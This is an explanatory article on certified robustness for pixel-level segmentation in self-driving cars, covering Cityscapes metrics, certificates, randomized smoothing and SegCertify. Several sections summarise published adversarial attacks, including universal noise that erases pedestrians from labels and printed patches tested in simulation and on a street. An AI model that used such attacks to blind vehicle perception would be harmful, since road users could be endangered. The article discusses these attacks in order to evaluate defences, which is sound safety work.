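# Certified semantic segmentation for autonomous driving: what the guarantees cover and what safe driving needs

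## Pixel labels in driving and what it means to certify one

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label, such as road, person or car, to every pixel of an image. Driving software uses it to work out which parts of a camera image show ground a vehicle can drive on and which show something to avoid. The neural networks used for segmentation are accurate on ordinary images, but a small, carefully chosen change to the pixel values can alter large areas of their output. One response is certified segmentation, which attaches to a pixel's label a proof that no change to the image within a stated limit can alter that label. Where the system finds no proof, it abstains, leaving the pixel unlabeled. The proof establishes only that the label is stable, so a certified label can still be wrong, and the value of certification to a vehicle depends heavily on this distinction.

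### One street scene and its nineteen classes

Experiments on certified segmentation of traffic scenes often use Cityscapes, a public collection of street photographs. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*) recorded it from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German, in spring, summer and autumn. They deliberately left out heavy rain and snow. Annotators then outlined everything visible in 5,000 of the images, which took more than an hour and a half per image. Each image is 1,024 pixels high and 2,048 wide, so a model has to label about 2.1 million pixels per image.

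The annotators used 30 classes, 19 of which count towards the benchmark score. Eight of the 19 cover road users and their vehicles: person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train. The other eleven cover the surroundings: the ground (road, sidewalk and terrain, meaning grass or soil), built structures (building, fence and wall), street furniture (pole, traffic sign and traffic light), vegetation and sky. A cyclist waiting at a red light is labelled rider because he relies on a device to move, but a woman pushing her bicycle along the pavement is labelled person because she is on foot. The kerb belongs to sidewalk, a cycle lane separated from traffic only by paint belongs to road, and a driver visible through a windscreen is part of the car. A dog on the crossing or a wheeled bin that has rolled off the pavement falls into a leftover class that is not scored, so a model loses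 no points for labelling the dog as road.

Even the reference labels can be disputed. When two annotators separately labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% after Cordts and colleagues excluded pixels that either annotator had marked as unclear. Here and in the rest of this literature, a "correct" label is one that matches a careful person's outline.

Researchers mostly report two scores. Pixel accuracy, as *Structured Knowledge Distillation for Dense Prediction* (2019) defines it, is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the number of all pixels. Intersection over union (IoU) looks at one class at a time:

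IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For the class person, TP (true positives) is the number of person pixels that the model labels person, FP (false positives) is the number of other pixels that it labels person, and FN (false negatives) is the number of person pixels that it labels as something else. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, of which 9,000 show road, 900 a car and 100 a pedestrian. A model labels every pixel correctly except for 60 of the pedestrian's pixels, which it labels road.

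| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| road | 9,000 | 60 | 0 | 0.993 |
| car | 900 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| person | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0.400 |

Pixel accuracy is 99.4% even though the model has missed most of the pedestrian, while the mIoU is 80%. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) reports a similar gap in real results, with a pixel accuracy of 97% and an mIoU of 81% for an uncertified network on 100 Cityscapes images. *AD-SAM* (Patel, Camarena and colleagues, 2025) reports an mIoU of 76.27% on Cityscapes with a deliberately limited training budget, and 64.74% on BDD100K, a driving dataset with more varied weather, light and places.

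Within a class, IoU still gives more weight to objects that cover more pixels, so a bus close to the camera counts for more than a distant one. Small errors also lower IoU more for thin objects, because a few misplaced pixels are a tiny share of a road but can be half of a signpost. Cordts and colleagues shrank the true labels by a factor of 16, enlarged them again and scored the result as if a model had produced it. Road kept an IoU of 97.8%, while pole fell to 50.9%.

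### Where pixel labels enter driving software

In a conventional design, the software first describes the scene, using pixel labels as part of that description, then plans a path and steers. According to Patel and colleagues, the planning step uses the labels to find the boundary between drivable and non-drivable ground, the position of fixed and moving obstacles, and cues such as lane markings and signs.

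According to Autoware Foundation's *Software Configuration*, the open-source driving stack VisionPilot uses one network to segment the drivable road surface, another to segment foreground objects, a third to pick out roadworks, and a fourth to detect the lanes and road edges that bound the driving corridor. Autoware Foundation's *Latest News* (2025) lists lane departure warning, lane keeping and hands-free driving as functions that the lane network supports. In such a design, a wrong lane pixel can affect the steering after only a few processing steps.

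Pixel labels lie on a flat image, however, and a planner needs positions in metres. Occupancy prediction supplies them by dividing the space around the vehicle into small cubes, or voxels, and predicting whether each is occupied and by what. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that voxels keep details of shape that a box drawn around an object loses, which helps planning and navigation. The systems that *M^2-Occ* (2026) examines typically combine several camera views, six in one common dataset, and are clearly vulnerable when one is missing. A voxel's label therefore depends on several images, so a proof about one pixel in one image does not extend to it without further argument.

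Robotaxi companies disagree about how much of this explicit description to keep. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and passes on objects, semantics and embeddings (learned numerical summaries). The company also validates safety while the car is driving. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, this module breaks a scene into dozens of items, including the road surface. By contrast, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, described a single end-to-end network that takes in camera pixels and other sensor data and directly produces the next driving action. The same network can output occupancy, road boundaries and semantics, which engineers use for debugging and training, but "the only thing that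 actually matters in the car is the control actions". Elluswamy argues that the hand-over from perception to planning loses information, especially about uncertainty. Waymo has tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Each company is defending its own product, so neither statement settles the engineering question. The end-to-end approach is still spreading, and Autoware Foundation's *AWF Blog* announced an open-source end-to-end model in November 2026.

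A proof about a pixel label constrains what the planner receives when the planner takes the labels as input. But if the labels are only a side output, the proof doesn't constrain the steering command, because the network doesn't compute that command from the labels.

### Perturbations and how to measure them

A network receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A Cityscapes image x contains about 6.3 million numbers. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that someone or something adds to x, so the network receives x + δ. The perturbation is adversarial if an attacker has chosen it to change the network's output while leaving the picture looking much the same to a person. Worst-case analyses usually assume the attacker knows everything about the network. Fischer and colleagues show a Cityscapes street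 scene for which an ordinary model's segmentation, after an attack, bears little resemblance to the true one.

Any guarantee needs a measure of how large a perturbation may be. The usual choice is the l2 norm, the ordinary straight-line length extended to many dimensions:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₘ²)

Changing a single number in the image by 0.1 gives a norm of 0.1. So does changing 100 numbers by 0.01 each, since the square root of 100 × 0.01² is 0.1. A limit on the norm restricts only the total size of the change, so an attacker can concentrate it on one pixel or spread it thinly over the whole image.

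The perturbation set consists of the changed images that a guarantee covers. With the l2 norm, it is a ball around the image x, containing every x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R, where R is the certified radius. Radii in published street-scene experiments are mostly below 1, which is the norm of the change when one colour channel of one pixel goes from zero to full. Researchers have also built certificates for other sets, such as rotations or small patches, but a certificate for one set guarantees nothing about another.

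### What a certificate proves

Write f for the model and fᵢ(x) for the label it gives to pixel i of image x. A certificate for pixel i at radius R is a proof that

fᵢ(x + δ) = fᵢ(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R.

A certificate differs from a test because it covers every image in the ball. An engineer can attack a model a million times, fail each time, and still not know whether the next attack would work. The ball contains far too many images to try, so the proof has to come from a mathematical property of the model. Randomized smoothing gets that property from a vote over many noisy copies of the image, so the certificate applies to the voting model, not the underlying network. Other methods get it from limits built into the network or from an analysis of its layers. The certificate covers sensor noise as well as attacks, as long as the change to the image stays inside the ball.

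A certification method is sound if it certifies only stable labels, and complete if it certifies every stable label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines certificates that are sound but not complete, which is normal. A missing certificate is therefore no evidence of an attack or a weakness, since the label may be stable even if the method is not precise enough to show it.

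A certificate's soundness can be deterministic or probabilistic. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) derives deterministic certificates, which hold with no allowance for chance, from networks whose outputs provably cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. The certificates of Fischer and colleagues are probabilistic because they rest on a finite sample of noisy copies, and an unlucky sample can make an unstable pixel look stable. Their procedure keeps the probability of even one such mistake anywhere in the image below a chosen α, which they set at 0.001. This probability comes from the random noise that the algorithm draws and does not depend on how likely an attack is or how difficult the street is. The limit is strict for a single photograph, but on video at the Cityscapes camera's 17 frames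 per second it would permit, at worst, an average of about one affected frame a minute, though the true rate may be much lower.

Both of those guarantees are pointwise, so they apply to each particular image, however odd it is. A marginal guarantee holds only on average over many images. Zargarbashi and colleagues offer one for image classification that needs much less computation. With α at 0.05, on average at most 5 in 100 future inputs would receive approval even though a perturbation had flipped the prediction. The guarantee does not hold separately for any class or type of scene, so all five could be night-time images of pedestrians. It also assumes that clean images on the road come from the same distribution as the calibration images. An α of 0.001 in one paper and an α of 0.05 in another may therefore describe different kinds of guarantee, as well as differing in size.

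Segmentation also raises the question of how many pixels an attacker can flip at once, which does not arise when a model gives one answer per image. The attacker has a single budget for the whole image, and a budget large enough to flip any one of many pixels may be too small to flip them all. Massena and colleagues use this to limit how many pixels can be flipped. Suppose each of the 100 pixels on a pedestrian has a certified radius of 0.05, and the attacker's budget is 0.1. Considered individually, none of the pixels is certified at 0.1. But in their bounded networks, the squares of the budgets needed to flip each pixel add up, so flipping n of these pixels takes a budget of at least 0.05 × √n. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can therefore flip at most four, and at least 96 keep their labels.

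That is a far better result for the pedestrian than 100 abstentions, and it suits a planner that only needs to detect that something person-shaped is there. However, it does not identify which four pixels might change label. The pixel-by-pixel certificates of Fischer and colleagues identify pixels whose labels all hold at once against the same perturbation, but they miss the robustness of a region where each pixel could be changed by some perturbation but no single perturbation could change many of them. Knowing which pixels hold matters more for a thin object such as a pole, which may be only four pixels wide.

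### Stable and correct are different things

In traffic, the model's best guess for a pixel is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, whether the pixel has a certificate or an abstention.

Suppose a pedestrian stands in the middle of a crossing in daylight. The model labels her pixels "person", and there is a proof that no change to the image within R would change that label. Certified pixel accuracy, the main score in this field, counts only pixels like these, whose labels are both correct and certified.

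At the edge of a parked car, where bodywork meets asphalt, the model's best guess of "car" is correct, but small changes to the image can alter it, so the pixel gets no certificate. Fischer and colleagues observed that their system abstains where several classes meet. Because the method is cautious, the vehicle loses correct information at these pixels.

Suppose a distant cyclist blends into a hedge and the model's best guess for those pixels is vegetation. If the model abstains, the error doesn't reach the planner. This seems to happen fairly often. Fischer and colleagues found that their certified model was about as accurate as the uncertified network inside it, even though it abstained on a share of the pixels. They concluded that the abstentions fell mostly on wrong guesses or on classes that the benchmark ignores.

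A certificate can be valid even when the label is wrong, which is dangerous. Suppose a man in dark clothes has fallen on an unlit road, and the model labels his pixels "road". If it also labels them "road" in every image within R of this one, the certificate is valid, because the definition only compares the model's outputs on different images and doesn't use the true label.

A model can qualify for a certificate at every pixel and still miss pedestrians. As a control experiment, Cordts and colleagues built a "model" that ignores the image and always outputs the label most common at each position in the training data. It scores an IoU of 80.0% on road, 0.0% on person and 10.1% on average. Because its output doesn't depend on the image, no perturbation can change it, and every pixel would qualify for a certificate with an unlimited radius.

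Trained models can also produce certified pixels with wrong labels. When Fischer and colleagues ran their method at full resolution with twice the noise used in training, accuracy fell to 34% while abstentions rose only to 40%, so roughly a quarter of the pixels had a certificate and a wrong label. Nobody would choose this setting for a car, and at the matched noise level accuracy was 88% with 11% abstentions, which left very few certified errors. But the certificates were equally valid in both settings.

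Massena and colleagues formalize this distinction with two measures. For evaluation, where the true labels are known, they set the radius of every misclassified pixel to zero, so that a wrong label never counts as robust. For operation, where the true labels are unknown, they define stability, which measures agreement with the model's own output on the unperturbed image. A moving vehicle can therefore use only stability. Certified pixel accuracy can be computed only for annotated images, not for the street ahead. It also does not show how the remaining pixels failed. If 80% are certified and correct, the other 20% could be abstentions, which the planner can detect, certified errors, which it cannot, or both.

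### Reading a certificate at run time

The definition concerns perturbations of a clean image x. A vehicle has only its camera image z, which may have been tampered with, and has no access to x if the two differ. Its software can therefore certify only that every image within R of z receives the same label for pixel i.

This is enough for a useful conclusion because distance is symmetric. If the tampering was no larger than R, then z lies within R of x, so x also lies within R of z. The certificate therefore covers the clean image, and fᵢ(x) = fᵢ(z), which means the clean image would have received the same label. Zargarbashi and colleagues treat the general case, in which the attacker's moves may not be symmetric. For example, if an attacker can only insert words into a text, the defender has to certify against deletions, because deleting the inserted words recovers the original.

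The conclusion holds only if the altered image z is within R of the clean image x, and the vehicle cannot check this because it does not have x. If the change was larger than R, the certificate is still true for images near z, but the clean image may have had a different label, so a certificate cannot be used to detect tampering. Even when the change is within R, the certificate guarantees only that the label is the one the clean image would have produced. If the model would have labelled the fallen man as road on the clean image, it labels him as road on the altered one too, with a valid certificate both times.

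An attacker who stays within R may still be able to make the model abstain on a certified pedestrian. The certificate around x fixes the label on every image in the ball, but it does not ensure that each of those images earns its own certificate. A pixel near the limit can lose its certificate after a small change, and the model then abstains. With deterministic certificates, the attacker cannot replace one certified label with another. A certificate for person at x and one for road at z, within R of x, would contradict each other, because the first already fixes the label at z as person.

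## The argument for certified labels in vehicles

The case for certified segmentation in vehicles has four premises:

1. The vehicle acts on pixel labels.
2. Small or local changes to the camera image can flip those labels.
3. Testing cannot rule out such changes, and neither can a defence whose only support is that it passed tests.
4. A certificate can rule them out, for a stated set of changes.

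All four are defensible, but most of the evidence comes from stored images and simulators, and there is less evidence from experiments that come closer to real streets.

### Which vehicles act on pixel labels

The first premise holds for a driving stack such as VisionPilot, but not for an end-to-end system such as Tesla's, which computes its commands without using the labels.

Dropping the labels does not remove the weakness, though. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested attacks meant to stop or steer complete driving systems in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The attacks used adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that cover only a small part of the scene. Some of the systems output waypoints, the planned points along the car's path, and the attacks on those systems targeted the waypoints directly. Such a car would need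 a proof about its waypoints, which a pixel certificate does not supply.

Even where the planner uses the labels, a flipped label may do no harm. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that mistakes an unfamiliar stop-type sign for another sign that also requires a stop, so the car still stops. Similarly, a planner would probably take similar care around a rider labelled as a person, but labelling a rider as road could be fatal. Most attack studies measure damage to the labels but not the effect on driving. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, noted that researchers had not yet studied whether attacks spread to later stages of the driving software. The CARLA experiments address that gap by scoring lane infractions, deviation from the route and the share of the route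 completed.

### What attacks on segmentation have achieved

Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) gave the clearest early demonstration in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*. They looked for a single noise pattern that would make a network miss the pedestrians in any street image. They computed the pattern from 1,700 Cityscapes training images and let it change each colour value by at most 10 of the 255 levels, which a person notices only on close inspection. When they added it to validation images not used to compute it, the network relabelled 92% of the pixels it had previously labelled person, while 86% of the other pixels kept their labels as intended. With a limit of 2 levels, the pattern hid only 34% of the pedestrian pixels.

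A second pattern made the network output nearly the same street scene whatever the camera showed, with 91% of pixels matching a segmentation chosen in advance. The patterns also worked on CamVid, another driving dataset, where the first pattern hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels. They worked less well on PSPNet, a more accurate network. The fixed-scene pattern cut PSPNet's IoU from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the output did not resemble the chosen scene. An attacker who doesn't know the network may therefore be able to make its output badly wrong without being able to choose what it shows.

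An attack that changes only selected labels is worse for a planner than one that ruins the whole segmentation, because the output still looks normal. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports attacks that removed pedestrians or cars from the segmentation, filled the gap with the labels of their surroundings, and left the other classes intact.

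Very small changes to an image can make segmentation less accurate. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked eight network architectures on Cityscapes and on a collection of internet photographs. Their smallest perturbation changed each colour value by a quarter of one level, so rounding to whole levels would usually restore the original image. Every model still lost at least 9% of its clean-image IoU. The most accurate model on clean images was not the most robust, so a benchmark ranking is a poor guide to robustness.

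All of these attacks alter the stored image, which an attacker on the pavement cannot access. Metzen and colleagues said that their method does not directly allow a physical attack. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that noise tuned to one image also stops working when the angle or the light changes, so it studies patches that somebody could print and place in a scene.

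In 2022 Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, tested such patches on stored images, then in a simulator and then on a street. On Cityscapes they pasted patches into images and compared them with random patterns of the same size. The table gives the mIoU for their largest patch, 300 by 600 pixels, which covers about 9% of the image.

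| Network | No patch | Random pattern | Patch built for varied positions and sizes | Patch built for one fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78% | 60% | 38% | 28% |
| BiSeNet | 69% | 54% | 19% | 5% |
| DDRNet | 78% | 65% | 45% | 9% |
| PSPNet | 79% | 67% | 1% | 0% |

In CARLA, Nesti and colleagues put the patches on a billboard 3.75 metres by 7.5 metres and tested three of the networks at three places. Patches built for one fixed position, which had been so destructive on stored images, did almost no more damage than a random pattern. Patches tailored to each billboard's location lowered the mIoU by 2 to 13 percentage points compared with a random pattern. They also printed a poster of 1 metre by 2 metres and photographed it in a real street. It changed a sizeable area of ICNet's output, but it did not affect distant parts of the image, and its effect weakened as the camera moved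 away. They concluded that the practical relevance of such attacks is open to question. *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, a follow-up by Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, again found that the damage often stayed in the area around the patch.

This is only partly reassuring, because a pedestrian may be standing next to the poster and newer networks may behave differently. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) show a patch changing the labels over a large part of an image when the network is a Swin transformer. They suggest that transformers may be more exposed because their attention mechanism can link distant parts of the image.

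Later work has tested patches on object detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. AdvAD, the attack in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), lowered detection accuracy more than three earlier patch attacks. On trucks in CARLA, it displaced the boxes and produced detections of things that were not there. These results apply to segmentation only by analogy, and Nesti and colleagues found segmentation networks harder to fool with patches than image classifiers. Overall, small digital changes certainly can flip labels on a large scale, and printed objects can flip some of the labels near them.

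### Why passing tests is not enough

Engineers can respond to these attacks by hardening the network and then testing it with attacks of their own. The most common way to harden it is adversarial training, which mixes attacked images into the training data. Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020), in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, proposed a version called DDC-AT. On Cityscapes, a six-step attack cut an undefended PSPNet's mIoU from 74.6% to 2.1%. With DDC-AT, the network scored 71.7% without the attack and 28.7% under it. Two other standard attacks did less damage, leaving mIoU above 50%. On a second dataset, running the main attack for 10 or 20 steps made little further difference, so Xu and colleagues treated results under many attack steps as the lower bound on performance.

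Four years later, the same trained networks were found to have no measurable robustness. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, attacked the published models with ten different methods and kept the worst result for each image. The limit on the perturbation was practically the same as before, about 8 levels per colour value. The mIoU of the DDC-AT version of PSPNet on Cityscapes fell from 63.9% on clean images to 0.01% under attack. (The clean score differs from the original one because Halmosi and colleagues processed the images differently.) The earlier attacks had missed perturbations to which the networks were already vulnerable.

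Their results for a second DDC-AT network, DeepLabv3, show how much the choice of attack matters. Its mIoU on clean Cityscapes images, averaged image by image, was 49.6%. Of the ten attacks, one lowered this to 45.3% and another to 0.6%. A tester who had used only the weaker of these two would have called the network robust.

The reason lies in what a test measures. Let A(x + δ) be the accuracy on image x after a change δ. Robustness is the lowest value of A over all permitted changes, and an attack tries one change, or a few thousand, and reports the lowest value it finds. The true minimum can't be higher than that value but may be far lower. A failed attack therefore gives only an optimistic estimate. A certificate works from the other side, since a pixel that is both certified and correct on the clean image stays correct under every permitted change:

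certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best known attack

Xu and colleagues had taken the right-hand figure for a lower bound.

Other defences have had the same problem as DDC-AT. Arnab and colleagues found that blurring an image, compressing it or shifting its colours before segmentation made one attack much less effective. When the attack took these steps into account, blurring and compression helped only marginally and the colour changes not at all. Some defences work better. Halmosi and colleagues trained networks on attacked images alone, and one of them, a PSPNet, kept an mIoU of 20% on Cityscapes under all ten attacks, which is again an optimistic estimate. Its mIoU on clean images was only 31%, against 66% for ordinary training.

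Averages can also hide which objects a defence protects. On the internet photographs, the strongest hardened models still segmented large objects fairly well, but the attacks removed small ones from the output. Pixel accuracy barely reflected the loss, though in driving a small object could be a distant pedestrian.

Testing is still useful for showing that a particular network is vulnerable, often quickly, and for comparing two networks under the same attack. But Yatsura and colleagues are right that a defence supported only by tests offers no guarantee against future attacks.

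### Whether certificates cover the changes that flip labels

The fourth premise is true by definition, but the argument also requires the certificate to cover the changes that flip labels in the experiments. Current certificates do not cover most of those changes.

The certified radii published for street scenes are mostly below 1 in the l2 norm, while the attacks above limit the change to each colour value separately. The attacked Cityscapes images were 1,024 by 512 pixels, or about 1.57 million colour values. Changing every value by 10 levels out of 255 gives an l2 norm of about 49, and changing every value by 8 levels gives about 39. The noise that erased the pedestrians and the noise that broke DDC-AT could therefore be far larger than any published radius. Only the quarter-level perturbation of Arnab and colleagues, at about 1.2, is close to the published radii. Patches are further from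 them, since changing every value in a patch of 150 by 300 pixels by just 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a norm of 3.7, and a printed pattern changes the values by much more.

A defender can fairly answer that these are limits of particular certificates and not of the idea. Yatsura and colleagues, for instance, built one specifically for patches. But the argument then has to be made separately for each set of changes, so evidence that patches fool a network does not support using a certificate against faint noise.

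### Objections from the road

The most obvious objection is that nobody seems to be attacking cars in this way, since every attack described above was a researcher's experiment. Abrecht and colleagues partly answer this. In safety engineering, risk combines how often something happens with how bad it is, so a rare but severe event can matter as much as a frequent mild one. Past driving is also a poor guide to how often attacks will happen, because that depends on what people decide to do. Yatsura and colleagues add that a new attack can be used immediately against systems already in service. If a whole fleet runs the same network, a pattern that works on one car may work on all of them. These are good reasons to prepare, but they do not show that certification should come first.

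Redundancy is a stronger objection. A poster that erases a pedestrian from the camera's labels does not erase her from the lidar, and Abrecht and colleagues list sensor fusion among the available mitigations. But Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, list published attacks on lidar perception and on the prediction of other vehicles' paths. Separate attacks on each part don't establish that one object in the street can fool them all at once, so the objection mostly holds. It is weakest for things that only the camera can read, such as the colour of a traffic light. Tracking over several frames helps against a label that flickers, but it helps less against a poster, which stays in view and may cause the same error in frame after frame. Nesti and colleagues left the use of time as a defence to future work.

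Ordinary errors also probably do more harm than attacks. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested how well several detectors recognised a stop sign and found that fog and a low sun reduced their performance most. They also point out that misdetections have already contributed to real accidents, and that perception remains inconsistent in bad weather despite sensor fusion. A certificate corrects none of these errors. The best reply is that the two problems need different methods, because engineers can estimate ordinary errors by driving more, whereas an attacker looks for cases that ordinary driving would almost never produce. Still, a developer who could work on only one of the two should probably choose ordinary errors.

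### Stability without an attacker

If attacks are rare, the case for certification depends more on whether stable labels are useful without an attacker. Arnab and colleagues argue that a network sensitive to tiny changes might misclassify a natural image almost identical to ones it has handled correctly. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors as inconsistent under small variations in their input. An engineer would be right to distrust a label that depends on the last digit of a pixel value, even when no one is attacking the system.

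The certified radius is again too small. Brightening a full-size Cityscapes image by one level out of 255 produces a change with an l2 norm of 9.8. Random sensor noise with a standard deviation of one level produces about the same change, and fog produces a much larger one. Nearly every natural difference between two photographs of a street, even two taken a moment apart, therefore falls outside a ball of radius 1.

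Natural changes are also far less harmful than adversarial ones of the same size, because nobody chose them to do damage. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Respect to Common Corruptions* (2020) tested many networks on almost 400,000 artificially degraded images and found that many cope well with realistic corruptions. For such noise and blur, an engineer learns more from measuring accuracy on degraded images than from a worst-case proof that covers only very small changes to an image.

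So without an attacker, a guarantee of stability at today's radii is of little use in itself. The abstentions that come with it may still be useful. If the pixels that fail certification are mostly ones the model has misclassified, as Fischer and colleagues suggest, then a missing certificate is a useful warning of error whether or not anyone is tampering with the image.

### What follows if every premise holds

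Suppose a vehicle's planner reads pixel labels, changes within some set can flip those labels, and tests cannot rule this out. If the vehicle has certificates for exactly that set, no attacker confined to it can replace the clean image's label at a certified pixel with a different one by any method, including those not yet invented. A developer who must rule out such flips, rather than just make them harder to find, needs some form of proof.

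It does not follow that the pixels on a pedestrian will be among those that receive a certificate.

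## Certifying labels by adding random noise

The first certificates for full-sized street scenes came from randomized smoothing. The software makes many copies of the camera image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and gives each pixel the label that wins the vote. An attack that changes the image slightly has only a limited effect on the vote, because the change is small compared with the noise. The certificate comes from calculating how large the change can be before another label could win.

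### The proof for a single label

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the exact limit for models that give one label to a whole image. The base model f can be any network. The noise ε adds to every colour value an independent random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed model returns the class that f is most likely to output on the noisy image x + ε.

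Suppose class A wins at image x, where f outputs A on a proportion p of all possible noisy copies. An attacker adds δ, so the copies are scattered around x + δ instead of x. The proof uses no fact about f except p, so it has to allow for the worst f with that p. Moving the centre makes points in the direction of δ more likely and points on the opposite side less likely. A loses the most votes if f outputs A on exactly those points whose probability falls the most. In that worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates A from the other classes.

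With a flat boundary, only the noise along δ matters, and in any one direction the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. For A to have a share of p at x, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The attack moves the centre towards the boundary by ‖δ‖₂, so A's remaining share is at least

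Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

A is certain to win as long as this is above one half, which is true whenever

‖δ‖₂ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25, a share of 0.80 gives a radius of 0.21 and a share of 0.99 gives 0.58. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone, because the base model could be the worst-case f. A real network is rarely the worst case, so its true radius may be larger.

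The proof assumes nothing about how f works internally, so it applies to networks far too large for other methods to analyse. But f has to recognise the scene through heavy noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a full Cityscapes image has an l2 norm of about 627, thousands of times the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this noise drowns out the attack, but it also hides detail in the image. An ordinary network performs badly on such images, so engineers usually train the base model on noisy ones. When Fischer and colleagues did this on Cityscapes, the network's pixel accuracy on clean images fell from 97% to 91%, and its mIoU fell from 81% to 57%. The much larger fall in mIoU suggests that the network got worse mainly on small or rare classes.

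Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it from n noisy copies and uses a lower bound that has at most probability α of being too high. If all n copies produce A, this bound is α^(1/n), which approaches 1 slowly as n grows. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of 4σ at α = 0.001 takes about 100,000 copies, even for a model that always outputs the same label. They used that many in their experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with one label each, and certification took 110 seconds per image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images this way at more than 1,500 GPU hours, and proposes estimating the radius with a surrogate.

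### Why two million labels are harder than one

Fischer and colleagues examined two direct ways of extending the proof to all N = 2,097,152 pixels of a Cityscapes image, but neither works.

One way to apply the theorem to segmentation is to treat the complete label map as a single class. The theorem then applies unchanged, but two maps count as different classes if they differ in even one pixel. Suppose each pixel's label changed in only one noisy copy in a million, independently of the others. The complete map would still come out the same in only about 12% of copies, well below the majority the proof requires. Real errors cluster, which helps somewhat, but a street scene has thousands of pixels along the edges of objects where the label changes far more often than one time in a million.

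The alternative is to certify each pixel separately and report the smallest radius as the radius for the whole image. One unstable pixel on the edge of a kerb can then reduce that radius to almost zero, and abstaining on one pixel means abstaining on the whole image.

Certifying each pixel separately also raises the chance of an error somewhere in the image. At α = 0.001, each test has up to a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying its pixel. Across two million pixels, that allows up to about 2,100 false certificates per image on average, and the probability of at least one could be close to 1. Dividing α by N restores the guarantee for the whole image, but each test then requires much stronger evidence.

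Fischer and colleagues compared the methods on an artificial problem with 100 components and two classes. The simulated base model made errors at a rate γ on 99 components and at five times that rate on the last one. Joint classification failed almost as soon as γ rose above zero. At γ = 0.05, fewer than 1 in 200 noisy copies would be correct in every component if the errors were independent. Separate certification worked at higher values of γ, but failed completely once the bad component became too uncertain. Their proposed method, SegCertify, could abstain on that component and still certify the rest.

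### SegCertify step by step

SegCertify sets a threshold τ of at least one half and asks whether a label's true share of the vote is above it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the base model on n₀ noisy copies and note the most frequent label at each pixel. Fischer and colleagues used ten copies on Cityscapes, enough for a guess at the winner.
2. Run the model on n fresh copies, usually 100 to 500, and count how often each pixel receives its guessed label. The copies must be fresh because a label chosen for doing well in one sample tends to look better in that sample than it really is.
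3. Compute a p-value for each pixel with a binomial test. It is the probability of at least this many votes if the label's true share were only τ.
4. Compare the p-values with a limit that accounts for all N tests.
5. Keep the label where the p-value is small enough, abstain elsewhere, and report the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(τ) for every pixel that keeps its label.

All the pixels share the same noisy copies, so with n = 100 the two million tests use only 110 runs of the network. The tests are therefore not independent, but the two corrections that Fischer and colleagues used for step 4 are valid however the tests depend on each other.

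The radius R depends only on σ and τ, which the engineer chooses in advance, so a pixel with unanimous votes gets the same radius as one that barely passes. This loses some information but simplifies the statistics, because the test only has to determine whether a vote share is above τ, not by how much. Raising τ increases both the radius and the number of abstentions.

A pixel can fail because its leading label has a share of τ or less, because the ten guessing copies pointed to the wrong label, or because the share is above τ but n copies were too few to prove it.

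### How many votes a pixel needs

If only one pixel of a full Cityscapes image were being tested, with α = 0.001, n = 100 and τ = 0.75, then 89 votes out of 100 would be enough to certify its label.

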